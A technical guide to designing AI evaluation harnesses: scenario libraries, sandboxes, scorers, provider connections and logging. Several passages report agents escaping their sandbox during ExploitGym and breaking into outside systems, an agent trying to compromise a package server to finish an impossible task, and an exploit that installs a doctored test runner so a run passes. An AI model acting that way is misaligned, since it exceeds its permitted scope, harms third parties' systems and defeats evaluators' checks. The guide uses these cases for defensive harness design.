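# How AI evaluation harnesses are built: where tests run, where controls sit and how evidence is kept

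## What an evaluation harness is and how one test passes through it

An evaluation harness is the software and infrastructure that tests an AI model. It gives the model a task, runs the code the model writes, scores the outcome and keeps a record. AI developers run their models through harnesses before release, and companies compare the scores when they choose a model. Public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute use harnesses to find out whether a model could do something dangerous.

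A harness for earlier language models only had to send a question, receive a string and compare the string with the right answer. Current models also work as agents. An agent calls tools in a loop, for instance to run shell commands or edit files, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. To test an agent, a harness has to give it access to a computer, where it can run code close to the software that is measuring it. In 2026, several models under test reached real systems outside their evaluation environments. Building a harness therefore involves security engineering as well as measurement.

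### Two meanings of "harness"

Published work uses "harness" for two kinds of software that surround a model, the evaluation harness and the agent harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the word from the straps that tie a horse to a cart, to the test harness of software engineering (scripts and stand-in parts that run a piece of code under controlled conditions), then to the evaluation harness of machine learning, and finally to the agent harness. An agent harness is the program that turns a model into an agent. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code is an example.

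*Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, distinguishes an evaluation harness, which wraps a whole agent and feeds it tasks, from an agent harness, which wraps a bare model and lets it act. Macedo draws the same distinction in terms of loops. The evaluation harness loops over tasks and collects scores, while the agent harness loops through reasoning, action and observation within a single task.

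The terms "harness" and "scaffold" are still used inconsistently. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of conflicting explanations of the two terms that one of its authors heard at a machine-learning conference. The glossary uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that executes. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, uses "harness" for the whole runtime around the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms. The least confusing option is to call the program around the model the scaffold and reserve "harness" for the evaluation harness.

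An evaluation harness and a scaffold have different functions, but they are often parts of the same program. Inspect, the open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute develops with the company Meridian Labs, includes ready-made scaffolds and runs them in the same process as the rest of the evaluation. An evaluation harness can also act while an agent is working, by capping the length of a run or deciding where a command executes, so Macedo's claim that it acts only after the work is over is too simple for agent tests. The scaffold also affects the score. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

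### The parts and their names

The terms for the parts are not standard either. Anthropic calls a single test a "task", Inspect calls it a "sample", and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a "test item". That guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union.

| Part | What it is | Other names |
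|---|---|---|
| Scenario | One test: an instruction, a starting state, the permitted tools and scope, and a way to score the result | Task, sample, test item |
| Run | One attempt by one model at one scenario | Trial, rollout |
| Orchestrator | The part that starts, schedules, retries and ends runs | Evaluation loop |
| Model connection | The client that sends prompts to the model and receives its replies | Model client |
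| Scaffold | The program around the model that makes it an agent: system prompt, tools, control loop | Agent harness |
| Sandbox | An isolated computing environment that executes the model's commands | Container, environment |
| Egress | Network traffic that leaves an environment, and the rules that permit or block it | Outbound access |
| Scorer | The code, model or person that turns the outcome of a run into a result | Grader, verifier |
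| Transcript | The ordered record of a run: prompts, model outputs, visible reasoning, tool calls and tool results | Trace, trajectory |
| Artefact store | The storage that keeps transcripts, files, images, configurations and scores after a run | Log directory |
| Monitor | A rule or model that reads activity during or after a run and flags or blocks what breaks the scope | Scanner |

The term "orchestrator" can be confusing, because in writing about agents it often means a controller that directs several agents at once. The table omits safeguards, which are the filters, classifiers and system prompts around a released model, because they belong to the developer. Safeguards still change what a test measures, and under the International Network's guide, evaluators should document whether they were on.

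### Inspect's dataset, solver and scorer

Inspect gives these parts a concrete form. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation, a task in Inspect brings together a dataset of labelled samples, a solver that produces an answer for each sample, and a scorer that evaluates the answer. An agent test can be this short:

```python
@task
def find_the_flag():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("scenarios.json"),
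        solver=react(tools=[bash()]),
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
        epochs=5,
        time_limit=1800,
    )
```

The file `scenarios.json` holds the samples. Each has an input, which is the instruction, and a target, which here is a secret string called a flag that the model has to find. The solver, `react`, is a ready-made scaffold that calls the model, carries out the model's tool call, returns the result and repeats until the model submits an answer. The only extra tool is `bash`, which runs shell commands. The scorer passes the run if the flag appears in the submitted answer. The last three lines set up a sandbox with Docker (a common container system), run every sample five times and limit each run to 1,800 seconds.

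The evaluator picks the model on the command line, not in the code, so the same task can run against any of the twenty-odd providers that Inspect supports. Inspect splits a scenario up, with its instruction and target in the dataset, its tools in the solver, and its machine in the sandbox setting. The `react` scaffold has an `attempts` option that is easy to mistake for the number of runs. It lets the model submit again after a wrong answer within the same run, which makes the test easier.

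### One run from start to finish

A run crosses several trust boundaries, which are points where the harness must not trust what it receives without checking it.

The orchestrator begins by loading the scenario. In the harness that NVIDIA's *Architecture* documents, the first call returns the prompt, the expected answer and, where the test needs one, a specification for the sandbox. The harness must immediately separate the prompt, which goes to the model, from the expected answer, which goes to the scorer. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the scenario. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) trust the benchmark's authors in *Who Grades the Agent?*, a proposal for grading coding agents securely. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, a system that checks whether a run stayed within its rules, distrust any code that arrives with a task unless it belongs to the scoring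 procedure. For scenarios from a public repository, the stricter rule seems the better default, and it puts the first trust boundary at the loading step.

Next, the orchestrator has the sandbox created. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* page, Inspect starts a separate sandbox for every sample, copies in the sample's files and then runs its setup script. What the harness puts in the sandbox matters because the agent may be able to read it. The harness of *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, introduces its evaluation files only after the agent has stopped acting.

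The scaffold then assembles the prompt from the system prompt, the instruction and the tool descriptions, and the model connection sends it to the provider. Unless the model runs on the evaluator's own hardware, the scenario's text leaves the evaluator's machines at this point. The reply also crosses a trust boundary, because the evaluator relies on the provider to report what the model produced. With black-box access, the simplest arrangement, the harness and the model exchange only prompts and replies.

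Suppose the reply contains a tool call to search the home directory for the flag. The UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Tools* page explains that the model only generates a structured request, and Inspect calls the corresponding function. That function runs in the evaluation process, outside the sandbox. Only the work it passes through the sandbox interface, here the search command, runs in the container. Asking for a sandbox does not move the tools, the scaffold or the scorer into it, which people setting up their first agent test can easily miss. A web-search tool, for example, keeps its internet access even when the container has no network.

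The UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that this layout is used because, if every command comes from outside the sandbox, nothing starts inside it unless Inspect explicitly initiates it. The weak point, according to the same page, is that an agent inside the sandbox might one day use an injection attack to reach Inspect's own Python code.

Such an attack would travel in the command's output, which crosses the boundary in the other direction. By default, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 megabytes of this output and raise no error when they drop the rest, so a program that needs complete structured data can receive a fragment without warning. A timeout or a refused permission can go back to the model as a result for it to handle, whereas a lost connection to the container ends the run with an error.

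The scaffold adds the output to the context, which is the text the model reads at each call, and sends the full context to the provider again. This continues until the model submits an answer or the run reaches a limit.

To check a flag, the scorer then compares two strings in the evaluation process, without using the agent's files. Many other tests depend on an outcome, which Anthropic distinguishes from the transcript. A flight-booking agent's transcript may end with the announcement that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The scorer has to look inside the environment to check an outcome, and for a coding task it usually has to run the agent's code. Houlamy and colleagues observe that Inspect's scorers run on the host but typically access the sandbox where the agent worked. By then the agent may have changed anything there. They cite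 an exploit of a benchmark task in which the agent replaces a download utility. The test setup later calls that utility, which installs a doctored test runner that reports success whether or not the agent solved the task.

Last, the harness stores the record. In NVIDIA's sequence, the harness verifies the answer, releases the sandbox and then writes the record, which includes the prompt, response, score, timings and any failure category. Files left in the sandbox may be permanently lost when it is released.

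### What each boundary has to guarantee

Zheng and colleagues model this path formally in six phases: setup, the agent's work, the handoff of that work, the computation of the outcome, the collection of the score, and the release of logs and feedback. They add six conditions that software can check.

- The agent cannot see protected material such as the expected answers.
- The agent cannot control anything that belongs to the scoring side.
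- Only declared objects cross at the handoff.
- The score comes from the trusted scoring procedure and from nowhere else.
- A crash, a timeout or malformed output never counts as a pass.
- Logs, feedback and leftover state do not carry protected information to the agent or contaminate a later run.

A seventh condition is that an accepted result means what the benchmark's designers intended. Here the model can only record that somebody has to review the case, because a correct file that the agent copied from leaked answers looks exactly like one it worked out.

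Even values that look harmless need limits. Houlamy and colleagues designed their grader on the assumption that the agent's code controls the whole test environment, but they still found a vulnerability in one of their own converted tasks. The trusted component allocated memory based on a number that the submission reported, so a large enough number could have exhausted the host's memory.

### Question-and-answer benchmarks and where harnesses came from

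A question-and-answer benchmark leaves out most of this path. Inspect's introductory example is SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its solver sends each question to the model once, and a second model call grades the reply against the target. The task has no sandbox setting because nothing the model writes is executed. Two trust boundaries remain, one around the question file and one around the model's reply, which the grader reads. A benchmark that runs a program written by the model needs a sandbox just as an agent does, even if it asks for only one reply. The International Network's guide covers the simpler kind of test and leaves agent evaluations to other documents, partly because they involve scaffolding design and sandbox configuration. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, add that an agent's "input" includes not just text but also the tool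 interfaces and the initial state of the environment, down to the file system and its caches.

An early and widely used harness is EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, the background to *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). On early multiple-choice tests, the software often compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters instead of having it write an answer. SWE-bench, which gives agents real bug reports from software projects, later used "harness" for the program that applies a proposed fix and runs the project's tests. Inspect followed in May 2024. According to *READY or Not* (2026), Harbor packages each agent test as a container with a verification script. Newer harnesses can also include older ones. NVIDIA's, for example, wraps lm-evaluation-harness tasks behind the same interface as its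 agent environments.

### An example with numbers

Many design choices depend on scale. An invented but realistic example is an evaluation with 200 scenarios, each attempted five times, for a total of 1,000 runs. The attempts are repeated because outputs vary, and Anthropic notes that an agent that passes a task once may fail it the next time. If each run takes 30 minutes and makes 50 model calls, the evaluation makes 50,000 calls and would take 500 hours, or about three weeks, with the runs done one after another.

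Each run's context grows evenly over 50 calls to 40,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), so each call adds 800. A model has no memory between calls, so the scaffold sends the whole context each time. The input for one run is therefore 800 + 1,600 + … + 40,000 tokens, or 1.02 million, about 25 times the length of the final context. All 1,000 runs together send just over a billion tokens.

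The model actually does what the scenario asks in 30% of runs on average, which is its true solve rate. A scorer that made no mistakes would pass about 300 of the 1,000 runs, with some variation due to chance. In a real evaluation nobody knows the true rate beforehand, and the scorer's count is the only estimate of it.

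## Writing the scenario library

A broken scenario lowers the model's score. If no answer could pass 20 of the 200 scenarios in the example above, the expected number of passes would fall from 300 to about 270 (assuming the faults are spread evenly across easy and hard scenarios), and the total would not show why. It also became clear in 2026 that an agent may start looking for a way around the sandbox when a broken scenario prevents it from finishing its task.

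### What a scenario package holds

A complete package holds an instruction, an environment image (the saved file system from which the harness starts the sandbox), starting files, tools, a scope, limits, scoring code, a reference solution (a worked answer known to pass) and a version number. The example below is invented, and its field names don't come from any particular framework.

```yaml
id: failed-logins
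version: 1.0.0
instruction: |
  /data/auth.log records login attempts on a server. Find the IP address
  that appears in the most lines containing "Failed password". Write that
  address, and nothing else, to /answer/ip.txt.
scope: |
  Work only with the files in /data and /answer. You should not access
  the internet. If you cannot finish within these rules, write the reason
  to /answer/report.txt and stop.
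image: registry.example/log-tools@sha256:<digest of the image>
files:
  /data/auth.log: sha256:<digest of the file>
tools: [bash]
network: none
limits: {seconds: 600, cpus: 1, memory_gb: 2}
scorer: |
  def score(files):
      return files.get("/answer/ip.txt", "").strip() == "203.0.113.7"
reference_solution: |
  grep "Failed password" /data/auth.log | grep -oE "from [0-9.]+" |
    sort | uniq -c | sort -rn | awk 'NR==1 {print $3}' > /answer/ip.txt
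```

The model receives only the instruction, the scope and the limits. The scope has its own field because a monitor needs the same text to detect a violation.

The phrase "in the most lines containing" matters because some Linux servers collapse repeated log entries into a single line with a count. In those logs, "the address with the most failed logins" could have two defensible answers, and the scorer would accept only one. The author also has to check that no two addresses tie.

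Scenario packages for harder tests contain more material. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents 898 scenarios that test whether an agent can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Each one includes the source code and build scripts, an input that triggers the bug, a description of the bug, and the compiled program with its launch script. The evaluator can withhold any piece of information about the vulnerability and switch individual defences on or off, so one bug yields several scenarios of different difficulty.

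A reference solution can also supply the expected outcome. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a framework that runs different benchmarks through one shared scaffold. It replays the reference actions from the state the agent started from and compares the resulting database with the one the agent left.

### Converting existing benchmarks

Most evaluators take some scenarios from existing benchmarks, which come in incompatible formats. Connecting each of *m* benchmarks directly to each of *n* agents takes *m* × *n* integrations. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how to reduce this to *m* + *n* by translating each benchmark into the Harbor format once and connecting each agent to Harbor once. Harbor supported 80 benchmarks and 22 agents in May 2026, which takes 102 integrations instead of 1,760.

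The translating program is called an adapter. Its author sorts the benchmark's content into Harbor's four parts (instruction, environment, tests and solution), rebuilds the environment and attaches the original scoring code. The author then runs the reference solutions, which should all pass but often don't. SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 software-repair scenarios, came with 15 invalid reference patches, and 9 more scenarios timed out. The scoring script for DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, needed eleven corrections before the benchmark's own answers got full marks.

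The next step is a parity experiment, in which the same agent, with the same model, prompt and settings, attempts the original and the converted version, by default three times each. Shi and colleagues report the mean score for each version and its standard error, *s*/√*k*, where *s* is the standard deviation across the *k* repetitions. The adapter passes if the two means agree within a margin consistent with those errors. On USACO, a set of programming-olympiad problems, the agent scored 40.3 ± 0.4 on the original and 43.0 ± 1.4 on the Harbor version. The difference of 2.7 points has a standard error of √(0.4² + 1.4²) ≈ 1.5, so it is a little under two standard errors.

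This rule is easiest to pass when the data are worst. The finance benchmark PIXIU passed with 90.1 ± 3.3 against 85.2 ± 6.4, and the check on the security benchmark CyberGym covered 10 of its 1,507 scenarios.

A parity result also applies only to the agent used in the parity runs. On GAIA2, a benchmark set in simulated apps, the agent scored 6.0% on both the original and adapted versions, and all 800 reference solutions passed. But when human reviewers later examined four GAIA2 scenarios, they found that the adapter never triggered the simulated events that the scorer was waiting for, so every run timed out. The parity runs had used the benchmark's own agent, while ordinary coding agents connect by a different route, which may be why the fault went unnoticed. It is safer to repeat the parity check with the scaffold that the real evaluation will use.

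### How Harbor-Index was chosen and what it measures

Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 6,627 scenarios from 54 benchmarks, spending more than $300,000 on compute. Much of this testing was redundant, since three representative scenarios per benchmark reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of the models with an average rank correlation of 0.92. Shi and colleagues also cite work showing that such shortcuts get less reliable for models stronger than those already measured, which are usually the models an evaluator cares about.

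From this pool they selected Harbor-Index, a set of 82 scenarios that is cheap enough to run repeatedly.

| Step | Scenarios left |
|---|---|
| Converted pool | 6,627 |
| Keep those that three leading models passed in at most 6 of 18 runs | 1,311 |
| A small model audits each scenario for faults | 307 |
| Fourteen human reviewers repeat the audit | Over 110 |
| Three senior reviewers choose for difficulty, diversity and insight | 100 |
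| Reviewers read transcripts, then repair or drop scenarios | 82 |

The audit required every check in the scorer to follow from what the instruction states or the environment implies. It also required the difficulty to come from the work itself, not from formatting or unstated tolerances. Human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In one SWE-bench Pro scenario, the scorer looked for specific log messages and element names that the instruction never gave, so a correct solution failed.

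Nine models then attempted the index, each with two scaffolds. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 28.0%, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and that run cost about $178 for the whole set. It scored 19.5% with Terminus-2, a simpler scaffold that works with any model.

These pass rates are low partly because of how the index was built. Its scenarios were chosen because leading models failed them, and one of those models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is also among the nine tested. Time limits were typically 1.2 times the fastest leading model's running time, and timeouts were the largest group of failures (453, compared with 445 answers that were far off and 361 near misses). For scenarios that reward faster code, the pass mark is the best result observed so far. The index is therefore better suited to ranking agents than to judging how much of this work they can do.

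### Live sources and frozen snapshots

Some scenarios need the web, which changes over time. Zhu and colleagues ran two retrieval benchmarks both online, with live search, and offline, where the agent searches a fixed collection of saved pages. The scores below are percentages. "Original" is the score from the benchmark's own software.

| Benchmark and model | Original | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|
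| BFCL Web Search, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.5 | 24.5 | 59.0 |
| BFCL Web Search, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.0 | 71.0 | 78.5 |
| MultiAgentBench Research, Llama-3.1-70B | 80.8 | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| MultiAgentBench Research, GPT-4o-mini | 84.1 | 30.6 | 68.3 |

Offline scores were higher in all four comparisons. Some of the gap comes from failures that have little to do with the model. A live score can depend, for example, on whether a website's bot filter blocks the agent that day. One question depends on who is currently headmaster of an English school. The agent answered it correctly offline, where it could read the school's own page, but ran out of steps online after the school's website blocked its requests.

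The gap reflects both the web's instability and the snapshots' effect on what there is to find, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. They built the collection from the benchmarks' own reference sources, which removes much of the searching and can give the answer away. Another question asks for the richest billionaire from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. The offline agent received a 176-character record about Zhang Yiming, the expected answer. The run passed even though the record puts him second on an unnamed wealth ranking, which does not establish that he is the richest person in China.

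Freezing search results can also hide a fault in the question. One scenario depends on the hometown of the fighter Jon Jones. The expected answer is based on Rochester, New York, but live search put Endicott, his birthplace, first. Because the snapshot leads every agent to Rochester, the results no longer show that the question is ambiguous.

Open internet access in the sandbox can also leak answers. Shi and colleagues warn that if the instruction contains a recognisable identifier, an agent can find the public dataset online and copy the answer from it.

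Frozen data is the better default for comparing models because it gives every model the same evidence and needs no outbound network access. The collection should include irrelevant, outdated and conflicting pages, so that the agent still has to search and judge. A smaller live set can show how agents cope with blocked pages and stale results. All models should attempt the live set in the same period, and the evaluator should report its results separately.

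### Version pins, private scenarios and marker strings

A scenario can change even if nobody edits its instruction, because the software it depends on can change. The owner of a registry can attach a label such as "latest" to a new image at any time, so the example above identifies its image by hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes whenever the file does. Shi and colleagues recommend pinning every dependency, down to system libraries, to one exact version, and they store a checksum of the scenario and the agent's version with each run.

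Pins don't hold everything constant. Some providers' model names are aliases for a model that can change, so the record also needs the dates of the runs. Pins also don't control the clock, and the outcome of one software-repair scenario depended on the calendar year.

Contamination means that a model saw a scenario or its answer during training. Generating the answer at run time is a partial defence. Each ExploitGym environment creates a new secret flag, so a model can't succeed by recalling an old one, although it may still succeed by recalling an attack. Wang and colleagues therefore have a second agent read the transcript and reject runs that reproduce a known public exploit.

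The usual defence is a held-out set of scenarios that the evaluator never publishes. If a model does much better on public scenarios than on private ones of matched difficulty, contamination is a likely reason. The provider of a hosted model still receives the private prompts, so the evaluator needs an agreement about what the provider keeps, and should retire scenarios after repeated use.

Published transcripts can also leak scenarios. Shi and colleagues released the records of 793,698 runs, which lets others audit their results but also puts many worked solutions online.

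A marker string, often called a canary, is a long random identifier that the author places in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for it and remove the files that contain it. Evaluators can also ask a model to complete the string, and a model that succeeds has almost certainly seen the benchmark or something that quotes it. Failure doesn't rule out exposure, since somebody may have copied the questions without the marker. The string belongs in the package and in any published transcripts, but not in the prompt, where it would reveal that the model is being tested.

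### Why solvability is a safety matter

In July 2026, agents attempting ExploitGym at OpenAI got out of their sandbox and broke into systems at Hugging Face, apparently in search of solutions. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, no model had solved 198 of the 898 scenarios (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the scenarios that agents discussed on an unsanctioned message board. An unsolved scenario was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

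These figures alone do not show that impossible scenarios caused the behaviour, because agents probably work longest on tasks they cannot finish, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason used the message board more. A case from training two months earlier, on a task unrelated to security, is more direct evidence. OpenAI had unintentionally given an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive without internet access. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to compromise an internal package server to reach the files.

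According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), agents often look for other ways to complete a challenge when the target is offline or the task is impossible, and evaluators should confirm beforehand that each challenge is solvable in principle. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems including broken tasks, misconfiguration and openings for cheating.

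Several inexpensive checks catch most broken scenarios:

- Run the reference solution in the finished sandbox, under the agent's own limits and through the real scorer. It has to pass.
- Submit an empty answer, which has to fail. Shi and colleagues cite an audit which found that τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, scored some empty responses as successes.
- From inside the sandbox, open every file, link and host that the scenario needs. This would have caught the spreadsheet task.
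- Match every check in the scorer to a requirement that the agent can know about.
- Try 1% of the library, then 10%, before running all of it, and read the transcripts wherever every run fails.
- Repeat the reference run regularly, because links die and software changes.

The main objection is that the hardest scenarios cannot always be proved solvable. Sometimes the purpose of the test is to find out whether a solution exists. ExploitGym confirmed that an input triggers each bug, but a bug that crashes a program does not necessarily let an attacker take it over. Only some of the Linux kernel scenarios came with a known working attack.

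Dropping every unsolved scenario would also have been a mistake. In the runs that Wang and colleagues published, the best agent solved 157 scenarios. The seven agents' totals add up to 369, so together they solved at most that many different scenarios. OpenAI's count implies that some model eventually produced a correct answer for 700. The two counts may not use the same standard, since Wang and colleagues also require that the attack use the intended bug, but hundreds of scenarios that looked impossible were probably solvable.

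A reasonable compromise is to label each scenario as proved by a reference solution, solved by at least one model, or open. Evaluators can keep open scenarios in the library, but they should run them separately, with stronger isolation and closer monitoring, and report their scores separately. They can still check that the target responds and the necessary files exist. The prompt should also give the agent a legitimate way to stop. Some agents will use this option to give up early, which may lower the maximum performance measured, so it is worth running a sample with and without it.

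### How to word the scope

Anthropic advises that every prompt state which targets, actions and parts of the network are in and out of scope. It recommends instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access".

A prompt's claim about the test environment can be false. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's preliminary view is that this contradiction may have led the model to question whether the systems it found were real. An instruction not to use the internet would have applied either way.

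Names can cause the same problem. In one of these cases, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Scenario authors can avoid this by using addresses that internet standards reserve for testing and documentation, such as names ending in ".test" or the IP address in the example above. A security scenario might read: "Attack only the web server at shop.test. You should not contact any other host. If the server does not respond, stop and report it."

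There is some evidence that such wording changes behaviour. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline with the scaffold and system prompt of its Codex product, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. The scaffold and prompt were changed together, so the result does not isolate the effect of the wording. Containment would also still be necessary, because if one run in ten compromised something at baseline, a hundredfold reduction would leave about one in 1,000.

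## Scheduling runs and connecting to model providers

Once the scenario library works, the orchestrator has to schedule runs from it, as many in parallel as the machines and the provider allow. Most of this is ordinary engineering, but carelessly chosen limits or retry rules can change the score.

### How many runs at once

To finish the example evaluation's 500 run-hours in 10 hours, the orchestrator has to keep 50 runs going at once. In that time, the evaluation makes 50,000 model calls, about 83 a minute, and sends 1.02 billion input tokens, about 1.7 million a minute.

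Those figures have to fit the provider's rate limits. GitLab's *AI Gateway rate limits* lists limits on concurrent requests, requests per minute, input tokens per minute and output tokens per minute. Agents tend to hit the input limit first, because they resend their whole context at every call. With a quota of 1 million input tokens a minute, the example would take 17 hours, even if the account allowed thousands of requests a minute. The load also rises above its average if all 50 runs start together, because they reach their longest prompts at the same time. It then peaks at about 3.3 million tokens a minute, which staggering the starts would avoid.

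Prompt caching reduces input costs because the provider stores the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when the next call starts the same way. In the example, each call adds 800 tokens to text that the provider has already processed, so 96% of the input is repeated. The sample price file on the UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* page lists $2 per million tokens for ordinary input, $2.50 for writing to the cache and $0.10 for reading from it. At those prices, the input costs about $2,040 without caching and $198 with it.

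But caches expire, in Anthropic's case after five minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Concurrency* page warns that when many runs share too few connections, a run's calls can be more than five minutes apart, which raises the price and uses up more of the token quota. If a call takes 12 seconds and 50 runs share two connections, each run waits about five minutes between calls.

Inspect finds a workable number of connections by trial and error. It starts with 20 and doubles the number until the provider first returns a rate-limit error. It then cuts the number by a fifth and increases it again slowly, up to a default maximum of 100. Server errors and network faults pause the increase but don't trigger a cut, because reducing the load would not fix them. The number of parallel runs matches the number of connections unless the evaluator sets it, so the example would begin with 20 runs,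 not 50.

### Limits, checkpoints and clean-up

Inspect retries failed model calls indefinitely by default, waiting 3 seconds before the first retry and roughly doubling the wait each time. Nine failures in a row add over 25 minutes of waiting. Under the 30-minute clock limit in the earlier code example, the agent would have less than five minutes left to work, and the scorer would still mark the run, almost always as incorrect. Inspect therefore also offers a working limit, which excludes time spent waiting for the provider. This count can miss some work, so the UK AI Security Institute recommends a clock limit as a backstop. For the example, 30 minutes of working time and 90 minutes on the clock would be sensible.

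Token limits have a similar problem. The final context in the example is only 40,000 tokens, but a limit of 500,000 total tokens would end each run around the 35th of its 50 calls, because text counts again each time it is resent. Inspect can avoid this by counting only output tokens.

A checkpoint saves the state of a long run partway through, so a crash does not destroy hours of work. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Checkpointing* page, Inspect saves the agent's messages, chosen sandbox directories and the event history. It does not save running programs, so a server the agent started will be gone when the run resumes. The default interval between checkpoints is 500,000 tokens, which is too long for the example, where the first checkpoint would come 21 minutes into a 30-minute run.

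METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, runs Inspect on cloud machines through its own platform, Hawk. METR's *Checkpointing & resume* page warns that checkpoints can fail silently. Most scaffolds do not yet support them, and Hawk saves no files from the sandbox unless the task names its sandbox directories. After a resume, the restored conversation could refer to work that no longer exists.

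Resuming also crosses a trust boundary, because Inspect copies files that the agent wrote into the new sandbox as root, the account with full privileges. Inspect checks the files first and refuses, for example, any outside the chosen directories. A retry also runs code that the log file names, so the UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* page advises retrying only logs that the evaluator trusts.

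Clean-up has to work after crashes too, or abandoned machines keep costing money. But it can also delete something that is still in use. When an evaluator resumes a run on Hawk, the platform clears the old resources only if it can confirm that the earlier job has finished.

### One client for many providers

Every provider has its own API, the interface through which programs send requests, and the same setting often has a different name in each. A harness can hide these differences behind a common client library, as Inspect does, or send all calls through a proxy, a separate service between the harness and the providers. METR uses a proxy that authenticates the machine making the call, picks the provider, handles retries and enforces which models that machine may use, according to METR's *LLM Proxy (Middleman)* page. A client library keeps the provider's key in the evaluation process, whereas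 a proxy can hold the key itself, so that the machine running the evaluation needs only a limited credential of its own.

According to METR's *running evaluations* page, evaluators must declare every model an evaluation may call, including graders, monitors and fallbacks.

A shared client library can make settings look comparable when they aren't. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) describes several such problems from a large project that ran agents on many providers' models. The project used LiteLLM, which translated "high" reasoning effort into 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI did not disclose what its own "high" meant. LiteLLM also recognised reasoning models by a pattern that matched only OpenAI's o-series names, so it could not set the reasoning effort for GPT-5 until somebody updated it.

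Sampling settings, such as the temperature that controls how random the output is, cause less trouble if the evaluator records them. Many evaluators leave them unset. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set no temperature in most of their runs for *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, which presents A2E, a system for comparing scaffolds. When a setting is left unset, the provider uses its own default, which can differ between providers and change later.

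Harnesses can also cache whole replies to save money when somebody repeats an evaluation. Unlike prompt caching, this can distort the result. If all five attempts at a scenario receive the same stored reply, the harness reports five runs when it made only one.

### Which model answered

The same model name in a configuration file can refer to different versions of a model. When DeepSeek released a new version of its R1 model, the hosting company Together AI began serving it under the old name the same day. By default, the routing service OpenRouter could send one call to a copy of a model stored at 4-bit precision and the next to an 8-bit copy. Kapoor and colleagues point out that evaluations from before and after such a switch cannot be compared.

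Anthropic's API lets an evaluator name fallback models to answer when safety classifiers block a request, so a single run may contain output from two models. Without a fallback, Inspect by default does not treat a refusal as an error, so the run continues and the scorer marks whatever the agent produced.

A score can change by several points depending on how refusals are counted. Wang and colleagues dropped eight network-security tasks from the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, because GPT-5.6 Sol refused to answer them. The model averaged 68.3% on the other 81. Counting the eight refusals as failures would have lowered its average to about 62%. The lower figure is appropriate for somebody choosing a product, but it doesn't show what the model could do without its safeguards. An evaluation report should therefore give the refusal rate next to the score.

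To interpret a hosted model's result a year later, a reader needs the following from the record:

- the model name that the harness requested, the name that the provider returned, and the service that handled the call
- the date and time of the calls
- the settings sent, the settings left at their defaults, and the version of the client library
- the system prompt and the version of the scaffold
- whether safeguards were on, with every refusal and fallback
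- every retry, resumed checkpoint and reply from a cache
- token counts and the reason each reply ended

*Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) follows good practice by reporting the exact API identifiers and the month of testing. Keeping raw requests also helps, because they show what the client library sent. By default, Inspect keeps only the first few for each model plus any errors, so the evaluator has to turn on full logging to keep the rest.

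None of this reveals a change that the provider doesn't announce. Repeating 20 fixed scenarios at the start and end of an evaluation can expose a large unannounced change. With five attempts at each scenario per round and a solve rate of 30%, the difference between the two rounds has a standard error of up to 6.5 percentage points, so small changes will go unnoticed.

### When a crash looks like a wrong answer

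Suppose 4% of the runs in the example crash for reasons unrelated to the model, and the harness counts them as failures. A true solve rate of 30% is then measured as 0.30 × 0.96 = 28.8%, and adding more runs does not reduce the error. Counting crashes as failures also distorts comparisons between models, because an outage at one provider lowers only the score of that provider's model.

Excluding crashed runs gives the right pass rate only if crashes happen at random. If 288 of 960 finished runs pass and another 40 runs crash, the pass rate without the crashed runs is 30%. With them included, it would be 28.8% if all 40 had failed and 32.8% if all 40 had passed. Reporting this range takes one line and shows how much the exclusions could change the result.

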